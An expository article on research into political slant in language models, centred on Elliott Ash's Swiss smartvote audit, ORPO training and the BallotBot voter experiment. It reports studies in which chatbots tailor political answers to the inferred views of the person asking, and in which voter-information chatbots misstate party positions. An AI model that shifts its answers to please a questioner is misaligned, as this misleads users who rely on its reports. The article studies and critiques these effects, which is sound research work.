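# Elliott Ash's research on political bias in AI language models

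## Elliott Ash and the measurement of political slant

Elliott Ash is an economist and legal scholar who studies law and politics through large collections of text. Ash earned a PhD in economics and a law degree at Columbia University and is now Associate Professor of Law, Economics, and Data Science at ETH Zurich, a Swiss federal university. Ash is also a Scientific Lead in the Swiss AI Initiative, which built the open language model Apertus. In RFBerlin's *About Elliott Ash*, Ash describes most of this work as using "text as data", which means turning documents into numbers and comparing their content statistically. The documents studied in the papers on Ash's publication list include judges' opinions, union contracts, speeches in Congress and episodes of Joe Rogan's podcast.

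Only a small part of that list concerns political bias in large language models (LLMs), the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text. In the one paper that addresses the question directly, Ash and four co-authors put a Swiss voter questionnaire to ChatGPT and trained a model to state the views of each Swiss party. Three other projects are closely related. BallotBot is a chatbot that Ash and colleagues tested on California voters in 2024. Apertus was trained to handle controversial topics according to a written charter that calls for neutrality. The third is a study of American newspapers that Ash and co-authors began before ChatGPT existed. It involves no chatbot, but it shows in some detail how to measure slant numerically.

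### What counts as slant

Political slant is a systematic tendency, in a text or in a model's answers, to favour one party, group or ideology. Calling something slanted assumes a neutral position, and researchers do not agree on where that is.

Some researchers take the average voter as the reference, so a model has a slant if its answers differ from the public's. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, cite earlier American work of this kind, which placed leading models nearer to educated liberals than to the population as a whole. Others measure from a midpoint between the parties, which can give a different result. Suppose 70% of voters favour a higher minimum wage, and one of two parties supports it while the other opposes it. A chatbot that endorses the increase has a slant when measured from the midpoint but not when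 compared with majority opinion, and the reverse is true of a chatbot that declines to choose.

A model can also misreport a party's positions. Anyone can check this factual error against the party's own statements without deciding where the political centre lies. The error is also independent of the other two. A chatbot with moderate opinions may misstate a right-wing party's programme, while one with strong opinions may report it accurately.

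Even when researchers agree to measure slant against party positions, the political midpoint differs between countries. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a Swedish study in which researchers had six models write some 148,000 texts on 107 political issues. They classified the texts as positive, negative or neutral and compared them with the parties' positions in that autumn's election campaign. Most models landed near the middle of Swedish politics, but Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. Two months earlier, the Washington Post had put contentious questions to the leading models and found that they consistently favoured left-leaning arguments, according to *AI Has An Opinion And It Usually Leans Left* (2026), a report by the Houston radio station KTRH.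 Both results can be true, since an answer may be centrist in Sweden and left of centre in the United States. But the two tests also used different tasks, so it is unclear from these results how much of the difference comes from the standard of comparison.

### Similarity of wording

One way to measure slant is to count the phrases in a text, without considering what it argues. Ash and three co-authors used this method in *Media Slant is Contagious* (Widmer, Abed Meraim and colleagues, 2022) to study whether Fox News, the conservative American cable channel, had changed the way local newspapers write. The *Economic Journal* accepted the study, which Ash lists under 2026.

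Widmer and colleagues built their dictionary of partisan language from about 183,000 congressional speeches from 2005–2008. (The abstract on Ash's publication list describes a different design, with a measure trained on Fox News against CNN and MSNBC, but by the February 2025 revision they were using congressional speeches.) They removed filler words, reduced the rest to their stems, and joined neighbouring stems into two-word phrases. They kept 14,224 phrases that both parties used and that also appeared in newspapers. A statistical model then gave each phrase a coefficient, positive if Republicans favoured it and negative if Democrats did, with a penalty that pushes weak coefficients to zero.

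In the model, the probability that a speech uses phrase *b* is proportional to exp(α + φK), where α captures how common the phrase is, φ is its partisan coefficient, and K is 1 for a Republican speaker and 0 for a Democrat. "Death tax", the Republican name for the tax on inheritances, has a coefficient of 2.48. Since exp(2.48) is about 12, Republicans used it roughly twelve times as often as Democrats did, relative to a phrase with a coefficient of zero. "Gun violence" has a coefficient of −2.51, a similar imbalance towards Democrats.

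To score a newspaper article, one multiplies each phrase's share of the article by its coefficient and adds up the results. Take an invented article with 20 phrases from the vocabulary, in which "death tax" occurs twice, "gun violence" once, and the other 17 phrases have coefficients of zero:

(2/20 × 2.48) + (1/20 × −2.51) = 0.248 − 0.126 = 0.12

The score is above zero, so the article counts as Republican-leaning. If the writer had replaced one "death tax" with a neutral phrase, the score would have been 0.124 − 0.126 = −0.002, and the article would have counted as Democratic-leaning. A newspaper's slant is the share of its articles that count as Republican-leaning. The method does not detect irony, so an article that ridicules the expression "death tax" scores the same as one that uses it in earnest.

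The model is not very accurate on a single text. It assigns 64% of speeches to the right party, where always guessing "Democrat" would get 55%. Averages over many texts are more informative. The model classifies 71% of Republican speeches and 42% of Democratic ones as Republican. When Widmer and colleagues ran it on cable news transcripts, which were not used in training, Fox News scored 0.48 and the liberal channel MSNBC 0.34. The two channels are in the right order, which suggests that the dictionary carries over from politicians to journalists.

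They used this measure to score the first 80 words of each of 15.1 million articles from 718 local newspapers. Counties where people watch more Fox News may have had conservative newspapers all along, so the researchers used differences in Fox's channel number to isolate its effect. Viewers spend more time on channels with low numbers, and the number Fox News got in a given place was largely arbitrary. Where a low number raised Fox viewership by one standard deviation, local newspapers moved to the right by about half a standard deviation, or a quarter of the distance between MSNBC and Fox. Stories about local schools and hospitals shifted too. Fox does not cover those, so copying cannot be the main explanation, and Widmer and colleagues think it more likely that readers moved right and newspapers followed. When they averaged the raw scores instead of counting Republican-leaning articles,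 the estimate fell to 0.31 or 0.41 depending on the controls, and the lower figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, applied the same idea to chatbots. Rozado compiled two sets of two-word phrases, one that Democrats in Congress use far more than Republicans ("gun violence", "minimum wage") and one with the opposite pattern ("illegal immigrants", "government spending"). Each model then wrote thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures. Rozado compared how often the phrases occurred in that output and in each party's speeches using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two frequency distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The model's text is closer to the language of the party with the smaller divergence.

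That party was the Democrats for every conversational model. Base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, leaned the same way but much more mildly. As a check, Rozado scored a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the scores correlated strongly (0.80) with the outlets' ratings on AllSides, a service that grades media bias.

Zero on this scale may not mean neutral, however. Rozado points out that Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English. Consistent with this, a model he trained on right-wing material used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones. The score also partly reflects the topics the models had to write about. One topic was "voting rights", which is itself counted as a Democratic phrase, but the list also included Republican themes such as immigration and states' rights, so the effect may cancel out. The models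 date from 2024 or earlier (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5), so the ranking is now historical.

Ash's publication list includes no paper that applies the newspaper measure to chatbot output, and neither does the July 2026 CV of the study's lead author, Widmer (2026). The closest work on that CV is a draft by Widmer and Tiffany Kreutschy, who had an LLM write political posts for American readers and randomly tailored them to the reader's party and other traits. The posts sounded Democratic even when they targeted Republicans, and matching a post to the reader's party made it more persuasive almost only among Democrats.

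### Questionnaire audits

Most published claims about the politics of chatbots rest on a simpler procedure, the questionnaire audit, which gives a model a political survey and scores the answers as if a person had filled it in. For each statement in the survey, the auditor prompts the model to pick from a fixed set of answers. The survey is often repeated because the model's answers vary. Each option has a value, for instance from −2 for the most left-wing to +2 for the most right-wing, and the average is the model's place on the scale. If real people have taken the same survey, the auditor can also work out whose answers are closest to the model's. Ash's Swiss paper includes an audit of this type, with questions from smartvote, an online service that matches Swiss voters with candidates.

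The procedure treats the score as a property of the model, much as one treats a person's survey answers as that person's views. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this assumption on six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and collected 30,990 responses. As in earlier audits, the models leaned left when given the usual prompt. All six did so on the Political Compass (a popular online test), a Pew Research Center typology quiz, and 1,540 Pew survey questions with recorded answers from Democrats and Republicans. Törnberg and Schimmel then took the 500 most partisan Pew questions and added one sentence to the prompt, in which the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat. In a follow-up on 30 questions, they also asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear.

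| Who is asking, according to the prompt | Questions answered more like Democrats (range over six models) | Models think the asker wants the Democratic answer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% | 75% |
| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

For a conservative asker, the share of Democratic-sounding answers fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six models moved to the Republican side of the midline. The shift for a progressive asker was much smaller. On the distance measure that Törnberg and Schimmel prefer, the models moved eight times as far right for the conservative asker as they moved left for the progressive one. They conclude that the models treat the anonymous auditor as someone who expects progressive answers and answer accordingly.

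The eightfold difference supports that conclusion less strongly than it appears to, because a model that already answers like a Democrat three times out of four has little room to move further in that direction. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that their data fit such a ceiling. The 75% figure could also be read differently, since a model that has to guess what somebody wants to hear may just name the answer it would give anyway. I think a control condition in which the asker claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI is more telling.

 

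That sentence changed the results by at most five points per model, as one would expect if the models were already answering as though the asker were an academic. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models directly who was likely to be asking, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. A score from a single prompt therefore describes how a model answers one kind of person. This does not make the left lean an illusion, and Törnberg and Schimmel do not say that it does.

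The adaptation seems to be much weaker in ordinary use, when the chatbot draws on remembered conversations, than when the prompt declares the user's party. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton asked 160 American ChatGPT users to put the same election questions to their own accounts just before the 2026 midterms, twice with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT made outright voting recommendations in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The analysis is preliminary, and open questions about Senate candidates are a different task from multiple choice.

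The neutral text a model produces also depends on the language of the prompt. In *Clash of Languages*, Wang (2026) generated about 74,000 passages with 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. For every combination of model, language and topic, Wang trained a simple classifier to tell passages in favour from passages against, and measured where the supposedly neutral passages fell between the two. The prompting language explained roughly five times as much of the systematic variation in that neutral point as the choice of model did. The models also shifted in similar ways. Each model's pattern across languages and topics had a correlation of 0.61 with the average of the other ten. A user who distrusts one chatbot's neutrality in a given language would therefore gain little by switching to another chatbot.

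Wang scored written passages, so the result may not carry over to questionnaires. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller test that gave five models the Political Compass questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. In four or five of the ten possible pairs, the order of the two models reversed with the language, so one model could be further left than another in English but not in Spanish. In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger compared American and Chinese models in English and Chinese. They found that language mattered more than the model's country of origin on issues related to China, but country of origin was the better predictor on American issues. Any audit in Switzerland has to account for the effect of language, since Swiss voters decide the same ballot question in several languages.

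### Readers' judgements

The political scientists Westwood, Grimmer and Hall measured slant by showing Americans pairs of anonymous answers from different models to the same political question and asking about the slant of each. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* reports 180,126 evaluations by 10,007 people, covering 24 models and 30 topics. Respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning towards the Democrats. They rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted, and they rated one widely used model as left-leaning on 24 of the 30 topics.

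Many Democrats saw a lean too, though they had the least reason to, so the distance between Republicans' own views and the centre cannot fully explain the result. The method also avoids the artificial multiple-choice format of the audits. However, it cannot distinguish a slanted answer from an accurate one that readers dislike, and a reader who does not know a party's programme will not notice when a chatbot gets it wrong.

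Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tested a short instruction that asked the model to be neutral. Readers then perceived less slant, Republicans especially, and on average they reported more interest in using the model again. The instruction seems to have worked by making the models use more ambivalent words. This helps if the complaint is about tone, but it has no obvious benefit for a voter who wants to know where the parties stand, because a hedged answer can still describe a party's position wrongly.

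The same researchers tested whether LLMs could replace the human readers, and found them poor at predicting whether a person would see another model's answer as biased. This matters for several of the studies above because they used LLMs as raters. Rozado had GPT-4o mini label the politics of the models' policy recommendations, and the Algorithms+Elections Project relied on two LLM judges, language models that score another model's answers, to detect a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation.

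## The Swiss study of ChatGPT and a model trained on candidates' comments

Smartvote holds candidates' answers to a common set of questions, along with short comments in which many of them explain those answers. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024) used the questions to audit ChatGPT and the comments to train a small open model. Ash and his four co-authors presented the paper in November 2024 at EMNLP, a leading conference on language technology, so its findings about ChatGPT apply to versions from that year or earlier.

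### The smartvote audit

Stammbach and colleagues gave ChatGPT the short smartvote questionnaire for the 2023 national election, which has 30 questions instead of the full version's 75. The prompt described ChatGPT as a research assistant in Switzerland and allowed only the answers "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" and "no". They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, to zero so that ChatGPT would give its most probable answer. Smartvote then listed the candidates whose answers were most similar to ChatGPT's.

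Seven of the twelve closest candidates belonged to the Green Liberals or their youth party. Stammbach and colleagues see this as confirming, for Switzerland, the progressive and pro-environmental bias that earlier audits had found in ChatGPT. This lean is mild by Swiss standards. The Green Liberals are usually placed third from the left among the six main parties, after the Social Democrats (SP) and the Greens and before the centrist Die Mitte, the centre-right FDP and the right-wing SVP.

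The list of twelve is also less reliable than it looks, because the short questionnaire is a poor guide to individual candidates. Bachmann, Sarasua and Bernstein (2024), in *Fast and Adaptive Questionnaires for Voting Advice Applications*, tested the 2019 version, which had 31 questions. At most about 40% of the candidates it recommended would also have been recommended by the full questionnaire. With all 75 questions, ChatGPT might have got mostly different names, though perhaps from the same parties, since candidates of one party tend to answer alike.

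The way smartvote calculates distance matters too. As Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues explain in *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025), the site codes the four answers as 0, 25, 75 and 100, squares the difference on each question, adds up the squares and takes the root. Suppose a voter answers "yes" to two questions. One candidate answers "yes" and "no", another "rather yes" and "rather no":

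√(0² + 100²) = 100  
√(25² + 75²) = 79

The lukewarm candidate comes out closer, although the other one gave the same answer as the voter to the first question. Without the squaring, both distances would be 100. In the smartvote data, Berdoz and colleagues found that candidates with moderate answers are recommended significantly more often, and that parties with many candidates for their size get more than their share of recommendations. Either effect could have helped put the Green Liberals on ChatGPT's list, but Stammbach and colleagues did not test for them.

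Naming a model's nearest party can suggest more precision than the data support, even with more questions. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared texts by six models with the positions of eight Swedish parties on 97 propositions. The Social Democrats were numerically closest to all six models, but none of the differences between parties remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

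### From questionnaires to referendums

Newer models show the same general direction as the Swiss result. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models the long smartvote questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 184 elected members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament. All 66 fell within a small area to the left of the average member, nearest to the Green Liberals and Die Mitte. Compared question by question, the models generally agreed most with the SP and the Greens and least with the SVP. The most common exception was for a model to agree most with the Green Liberals. Chinese and Western models did not differ detectably.

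Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote yes or no on 48 Swiss federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. For each referendum, the models got the summary from the official booklet that citizens receive before the vote. Google's Gemini refused 98% of the time in the main German version of the test, which left eight usable models. Barmettler measured how often each model's vote matched each party's official recommendation.

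On the referendums, the left-wing lean disappeared, and most models agreed most with Die Mitte and the FDP. The correlation between how far right a party is and how much a model agreed with it averaged −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 on the referendums, though the referendum correlation was not significant for any single model. A model's position on the questionnaire also did not predict which side it favoured in the referendums.

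Barmettler suggests that the models became more cautious once they faced a specific bill. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects more proposals will agree with them less, even if its views on left–right questions stay the same. Grok and Mistral fit this description well. They voted no in 45 and 40 of the 48 referendums, respectively, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates.

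Another possible explanation for the move to the centre is memory, since the referendum results may have been in the models' training data. GPT-5.4 sided with the winners in 97.9% of the referendums. Barmettler argues that memory cannot explain the move, because knowing a result does not determine which party's recommendation a model will match. But for GPT-5.4 it very nearly does, because a model that always sides with the winners agrees with each party exactly as often as that party wins, and the centre parties usually win Swiss referendums. This objection applies less to a model like Grok, which matched only 60% of the results. Barmettler also found no significant drop in how often models matched the results of referendums held after their release, but the two models with published figures had only eight such votes each.

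The change from four answers to two may also have contributed, as Barmettler acknowledges. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) tested models on real decisions from other countries (2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions), and they still came out centre-left. The Swiss result may therefore have more to do with referendums, or with Switzerland, than with the difference between principles and practical decisions.

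Language affected some models' answers much more than others'. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh in 98% of the referendums, but Mistral did so in only half.

### Speaking for a party

Stammbach and colleagues also tested whether models report party positions accurately. They told each model that it was a Swiss policy adviser and a member of a particular party, then asked for its opinion on an issue. In their published example, the issue was whether the state should do more to promote equal educational opportunities.

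ChatGPT gave almost the same answer for the SP, the FDP and the SVP. It answered yes and said that tuition vouchers for pupils from low-income families could help. Its answer for Die Mitte was worded differently but also mentioned vouchers. Stammbach and colleagues rated the match with the party's real position as high for the SP, medium for Die Mitte and low for the FDP and the SVP. The model they trained on candidates' comments gave a different answer for each party. For the FDP, it replied that schools are the responsibility of the cantons (the Swiss states). For the SVP, it replied that promoting low-achieving pupils is not the solution.

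To see whether this happened on other issues, they measured the overlap in wording between a model's answers for different parties using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either. For example, the invented answers "cantons should fund schools" and "cantons should close schools" share three of five distinct words, so their similarity is 0.6. Scores range from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for texts with identical vocabularies.

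The trained model's answers had an average similarity of 0.24, about half the figure for ChatGPT 3.5, so they varied more, but this doesn't show that they were right. The two invented answers score 0.6 even though they are opposites, and two answers with the same meaning could score 0 if they used different words. Length may also have affected the scores, because longer texts tend to share more common words, and ChatGPT's answers in the published example were much longer than the trained model's.

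Dormuth, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*, used a firmer standard for accuracy, the parties' own answers to the 38 statements in Wahl-O-Mat, the German counterpart of smartvote. Before the German election of February 2025, they compared these answers with the positions reported by two chatbots designed to inform voters. One chatbot, Wahl.Chat, differed from the parties in 25% of cases, and the other, WAHLWEISE, in more than half. Most of Wahl.Chat's errors involved a neutral answer in place of a clear one or the reverse, but in 5.5% of cases it reported the opposite of the party's position. The FDP, for instance, wanted to keep allowing new heating systems that run entirely on fossil fuels, but Wahl.Chat inferred from the party's praise of climate-friendly technology that it opposed them. The chatbot made this mistake even though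 it could look up passages in the party manifestos.

### Training on candidates' comments

Stammbach and colleagues tried to correct such errors through alignment training, which makes a model's answers fit stated preferences. They had about 100,000 comments that candidates wrote for smartvote before the 2015, 2019 and 2023 elections. They used 92,986 of these, on 203 issues, to train the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model). They set aside seven issues for development and another seven for the final test, all of which smartvote first asked about in 2023. To do well on these, the model had to infer a party's position from its candidates' comments on other issues.

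Each training example has a prompt that names a party, a language and an issue, followed by two comments on that issue in that language. The preferred comment is by a candidate of the named party, and the rejected one is by a candidate of another party. The two often differ mainly in their politics, so the model has to learn the political difference.

The training method was odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in *ORPO* (2024). They had noticed a problem with ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns only to imitate the preferred answers. When they trained a small model this way, the rejected answers became more probable too. A model that learns to write like an SP candidate, for example, also learns to write like Swiss candidates in general, including those of the SVP. ORPO therefore adds a second term to the loss, the quantity that training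 tries to reduce:

loss = imitation loss + λ × contrast loss

contrast loss = −log σ(log(odds of preferred / odds of rejected))

The odds of an answer are P/(1 − P), where P is the geometric mean of the likelihoods of its words and parts of words. Using a mean makes long and short comments comparable. The function σ converts the logarithm of a ratio *r* into r/(1 + r), and λ sets the weight of the contrast.

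Suppose the prompt asks for the FDP's view, and the model gives the FDP comment a likelihood of 0.4 and the SVP comment 0.2. The odds are 0.4/0.6 = 0.667 and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and their ratio is 2.67. The contrast loss is −log(2.67/3.67) = 0.318. If the two comments were equally likely, the ratio would be 1 and the loss 0.693. If the likelihoods were swapped, the loss would be 1.30. Training reduces the loss by making the FDP comment more likely relative to the SVP one.

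The contrast is a small part of the total loss. In this example, the imitation loss is −log 0.4 = 0.916, and the contrast adds only 0.03 when λ is 0.1, one of the values Hong, Lee and Thorne used. But the contrast is the only part that acts directly on the rejected comment.

Drawing the rejected comment from any other party is a problem because parties often agree. An SP comment in favour of higher health-insurance subsidies may be paired with a rejected Green comment that supports them too. ORPO then makes the model less likely to express a view that the SP really holds. Over many examples, this could exaggerate the differences between allied parties, and the exaggeration would show up as an improvement on the word-overlap measure.

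### How good the trained model was

Stammbach and colleagues also compared the models' answers with real candidates' comments on the 14 issues they had set aside. They used MAUVE, a measure that represents the texts numerically with another language model and then estimates how similar the two collections are. A higher score means the generated texts are closer to the human ones.

| Model | Preparation | MAUVE score |
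|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.08 |
| GPT-4o | None | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | None | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.38 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | Examples in the prompt | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 | ORPO | 0.64 |

The gap between 0.38 and 0.64 is the best evidence that the contrast helped, since both versions of Llama 3 learned from the same comments. However, the two versions also differed in other training settings, and Stammbach and colleagues did not tune the settings for either. The results also do not show that ORPO is better than its main alternatives. The researchers tried two other alignment methods but dropped them after a first look at the output.

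MAUVE scores reflect style as well as content, so a model can score higher by writing briefly and bluntly, as the candidates do. Just adding examples to the prompt raised ChatGPT's score from 0.24 to 0.49, more than half of the way to the ORPO model's score. The examples may have given ChatGPT some information about the parties, but they also showed it what a smartvote comment looks like.

Human judgement is a better test of accuracy. Stammbach and colleagues hired an annotator with a degree in political science to compare pairs of answers from different models and choose the one closer to the party's position. The ORPO model won about 60% of its comparisons. To check the annotator, the researchers judged 40 items themselves, with help from the mayor of a Swiss city. Their judgements agreed with the annotator's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.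 Excluding cases that either side had called a tie raised kappa to 0.84, so the two sides seldom picked opposite winners.

The reasons for the choices are less favourable to the trained model. In 35 of the decided comparisons that involved the ORPO model, the losing answer was inaccurate, and the model won 21 of these, or 60%. That is too few comparisons to rule out chance. In another 27, the losing answer had less nuance, and the model won only 44%. It also won half of six miscellaneous cases, for a total of about 36 wins out of 68, or 53%, noticeably below the headline figure. Given the word-overlap results and the examples, the ORPO model probably did represent the parties more accurately than ChatGPT 3.5, but the human evaluation is too small to show by how much.

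Stammbach and colleagues do not report separate results by language, so it is also unclear how well the model worked outside German. Good performance in German could hide poor performance in Italian, which made up 2.2% of the training comments, or roughly 2,000. That is about ten comments for each of the 203 issues, for all parties together. Romansh, the fourth national language, does not appear in the language statistics. The study also compared a small model with the chatbots of 2024, so its results do not show whether a current model would still need this training to express the FDP's positions.

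### Balanced overviews

Because few voters want a chatbot that gives only one party's views, Stammbach and colleagues propose using the trained model to produce a balanced overview, which summarises several parties' positions without taking a side. The model first answers the question once for each party, and GPT-4o then combines the answers into one text.

They ran it twice on the question about educational opportunity. With ChatGPT's answers as input, GPT-4o's summary described a "broad consensus among major political parties" in favour of more state action, with tutoring vouchers as a widely supported measure. No such consensus existed. GPT-4o had summarised its input correctly, but the input was four versions of the same progressive answer. A reader would have had little reason to suspect this, because the text sounds impartial and endorses no party.

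The overview based on the trained model's answers described real disagreement. Some parties wanted more state involvement, others considered education a matter for the cantons, and others thought existing opportunities were sufficient. But it named no parties, so a voter could not tell who held which view. The paper gives this one pair of overviews as an illustration and does not measure balance over a larger set.

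GPT-4o could reintroduce a slant when it combines the parties' answers, even if each answer is accurate. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, summarise 50 debates from the European Parliament. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers compared the reconstruction with the original speech. The reconstructions were closer for speakers from left-of-centre parties, mainly because the summaries left out more of what the others had said. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not help. The researchers also tried summarising each speech separately before combining the results, much as the Swiss procedure does. This reduced the disadvantage of speaking in the middle of a debate, but differences between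 parties persisted. Four short party statements are easier to summarise than a long debate, so the problem may be smaller in the Swiss case.

Language models can also lean right. In *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), models summarised sets of news articles that contained equal shares of left, centre and right. About half of the output from Llama 3 models leaned right, while small Qwen models from China's Alibaba leaned left. Centrist views were under-represented in almost every case, making up between 4% and 22% of the output instead of a third. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries of 1,000 Americans' opinions on each of two questions, and every model represented minority opinions less well than the rest. A Swiss overview could similarly under-represent the SVP's view on an issue where most parties agree and only the SVP objects.

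## A randomised experiment with California voters

In *BallotBot* (2025), Ash, Galletta and Opocher studied how a political chatbot affects the people who use it. Stammbach and colleagues could not show this because they did not test their balanced overviews on voters. The experiment took place in California before the November 2024 election, when voters decided ten statewide ballot measures, known there as propositions. It compared a chatbot that answered questions using the state's official voter guide with the guide itself. The working paper is under revision for the *Economic Journal*.

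### How the chatbot worked

The 144-page guide covers each measure in four or five pages, which contain a summary, an impartial analysis of the likely effects, and arguments and rebuttals from supporters and opponents. Ash and his co-authors chose three measures. Proposition 32 would have raised the minimum wage to $18 an hour, Proposition 33 would have let cities expand rent control, and Proposition 36 increased penalties for some drug and theft crimes.

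BallotBot ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with a separate version for each measure. It used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first finds passages relevant to the user's question and the LLM then writes an answer from them. In 746 of 6,805 exchanges (11%), BallotBot gave no answer, often because the search found nothing relevant.

Ash and colleagues say the chatbot drew only on the guide, but they do not publish its instructions, so readers cannot tell whether it was told to avoid taking sides. They also do not report checking its answers for slant. The one conversation they print is even-handed. BallotBot listed arguments for and against when the user asked about controversies over the minimum wage. When asked about job losses, it gave the state analyst's estimate that employment would change by less than a quarter of 1%. But one conversation is weak evidence, and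 a balanced source does not guarantee balanced answers, as Cunningham and colleagues found with parliamentary debates.

### Design and changes of plan

Ash and colleagues recruited 1,463 Californians through the survey company Prolific in October 2024. Each person got one of the three measures at random, and then either BallotBot (732 people) or a web version of the guide (731). They answered five multiple-choice questions with that source open on the page and earned 20 cents per correct answer. Two questions were basic, with answers in the first page or two of the guide, and three were in-depth, with answers further in.

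About a week later, 1,169 of the participants took a similar quiz without the chatbot or the guide. A third survey, which began the day after the election, covered whether and how the 913 remaining participants had voted. More than a third of the original participants had dropped out by then, at similar rates in both groups.

The experiment departed in several ways from the pre-analysis plan that Ash, Galletta and Opocher (2024) registered as *Ballotbot*. They had planned for about 2,400 participants, two waves, the larger GPT-4o model and four levels of question difficulty. The planned outcomes did not include overconfidence or two of the engagement measures, so those results are exploratory. They also planned to report results separately by political preference, but the paper does not include them. Those results would have been useful because a slanted chatbot might affect Democrats and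 Republicans differently.

### Knowledge, confidence and engagement

The 95% intervals below are each estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the standard error that Ash and colleagues report. Differences between percentages are in percentage points.

| Outcome | Guide group | Effect of BallotBot | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-depth questions correct | 75.7% | +13.7 | 11.2 to 16.2 |
| Basic questions correct | 82.1% | −0.9 | −3.8 to 2.0 |
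| Overconfidence on in-depth questions | 24.8% | −13.6 | −16.7 to −10.5 |
| Payment requested for another question, after seeing one's score | 45 cents | −2.7 cents | −6.2 to 0.8 |
| The same, people with little prior knowledge | 47 cents | −6.3 cents | −11.2 to −1.4 |
| Time spent on one's own question | 24.7 s | +19.8 s | 15.8 to 23.8 |
| Opened material on another measure | 6.8% | +4.8 | 2.1 to 7.5 |
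| Questions correct a week later | 66.2% | −0.3 | −3.6 to 3.0 |
| Voted on the assigned measure | 85.0% | −0.7 | −5.2 to 3.8 |
| Voted yes on Proposition 32 (minimum wage) | 65.6% | +1.0 | −10.0 to 12.0 |
| Voted yes on Proposition 33 (rent control) | 53.3% | +8.6 | −4.7 to 21.9 |
| Voted yes on Proposition 36 (penalties) | 52.7% | +9.0 | −3.3 to 21.3 |

The gain on in-depth questions is large, but it comes from finding answers rather than remembering them. About a third of the messages to BallotBot were quiz questions that participants had pasted in, and the two groups scored the same a week later. At least one question also treated a campaign claim as fact. It asked how the minimum wage affects small businesses and communities "according to Proposition 32", and the answer counted as correct was the supporters' argument that it boosts local spending and job creation. The opponents' argument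 that it hurts small businesses by raising costs counted as wrong.

Ash and colleagues conclude that BallotBot made people better at judging their own performance, because fewer of them were sure of a wrong answer. But BallotBot users gave fewer wrong answers to begin with. Their error rate on in-depth questions was 56% lower than the guide group's, and their overconfidence was 55% lower. People who got an answer wrong therefore seem to have been about as sure of it in both groups. (The guide group's overconfidence is also slightly higher than its error rate of 24.3%, which is impossible if both are shares of the same answers.)

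To measure the perceived cost of information, Ash and colleagues asked participants how much they would need to be paid, up to $1, to answer one more question. The software then drew a random amount. If the participant's request was no higher than the draw, they answered the question and received the amount they had requested. The average request was about the same in both groups. It was lower with BallotBot only among people who had just seen their quiz score and either knew little about the measure beforehand or had no college degree.

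As the paper describes it, this rule encourages people to ask for more than the least they would accept. Someone willing to answer for nothing would maximise the expected payment by asking for 50 cents. In the standard version of the task, participants receive the random amount rather than the amount they requested, which removes that incentive. The requests are therefore a poor measure of the least people would accept, although a difference between the groups may still be meaningful.

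The engagement results are mixed. Participants with BallotBot spent 80% longer looking for answers to questions they had written down as important to their vote, but they were no more likely to find them. Some of the extra time may have gone into typing and waiting. The share of participants who opened material on another measure rose from about 7% to 12%, which is better evidence of curiosity.

BallotBot users were no more likely than guide users to return to their source in the following week. Republicans made up 4% of the 105 people who reopened BallotBot and 18% of those who did not. There was no such gap among guide users. The numbers are small, and the paper does not explore the reason for the gap.

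### What the voting results can rule out

Ash and colleagues found no clear effect on how people voted, but the intervals are wide because only 218 to 262 people reported a vote on each measure. For rent control, the interval runs from a 5-point fall in the yes vote to a 22-point rise.

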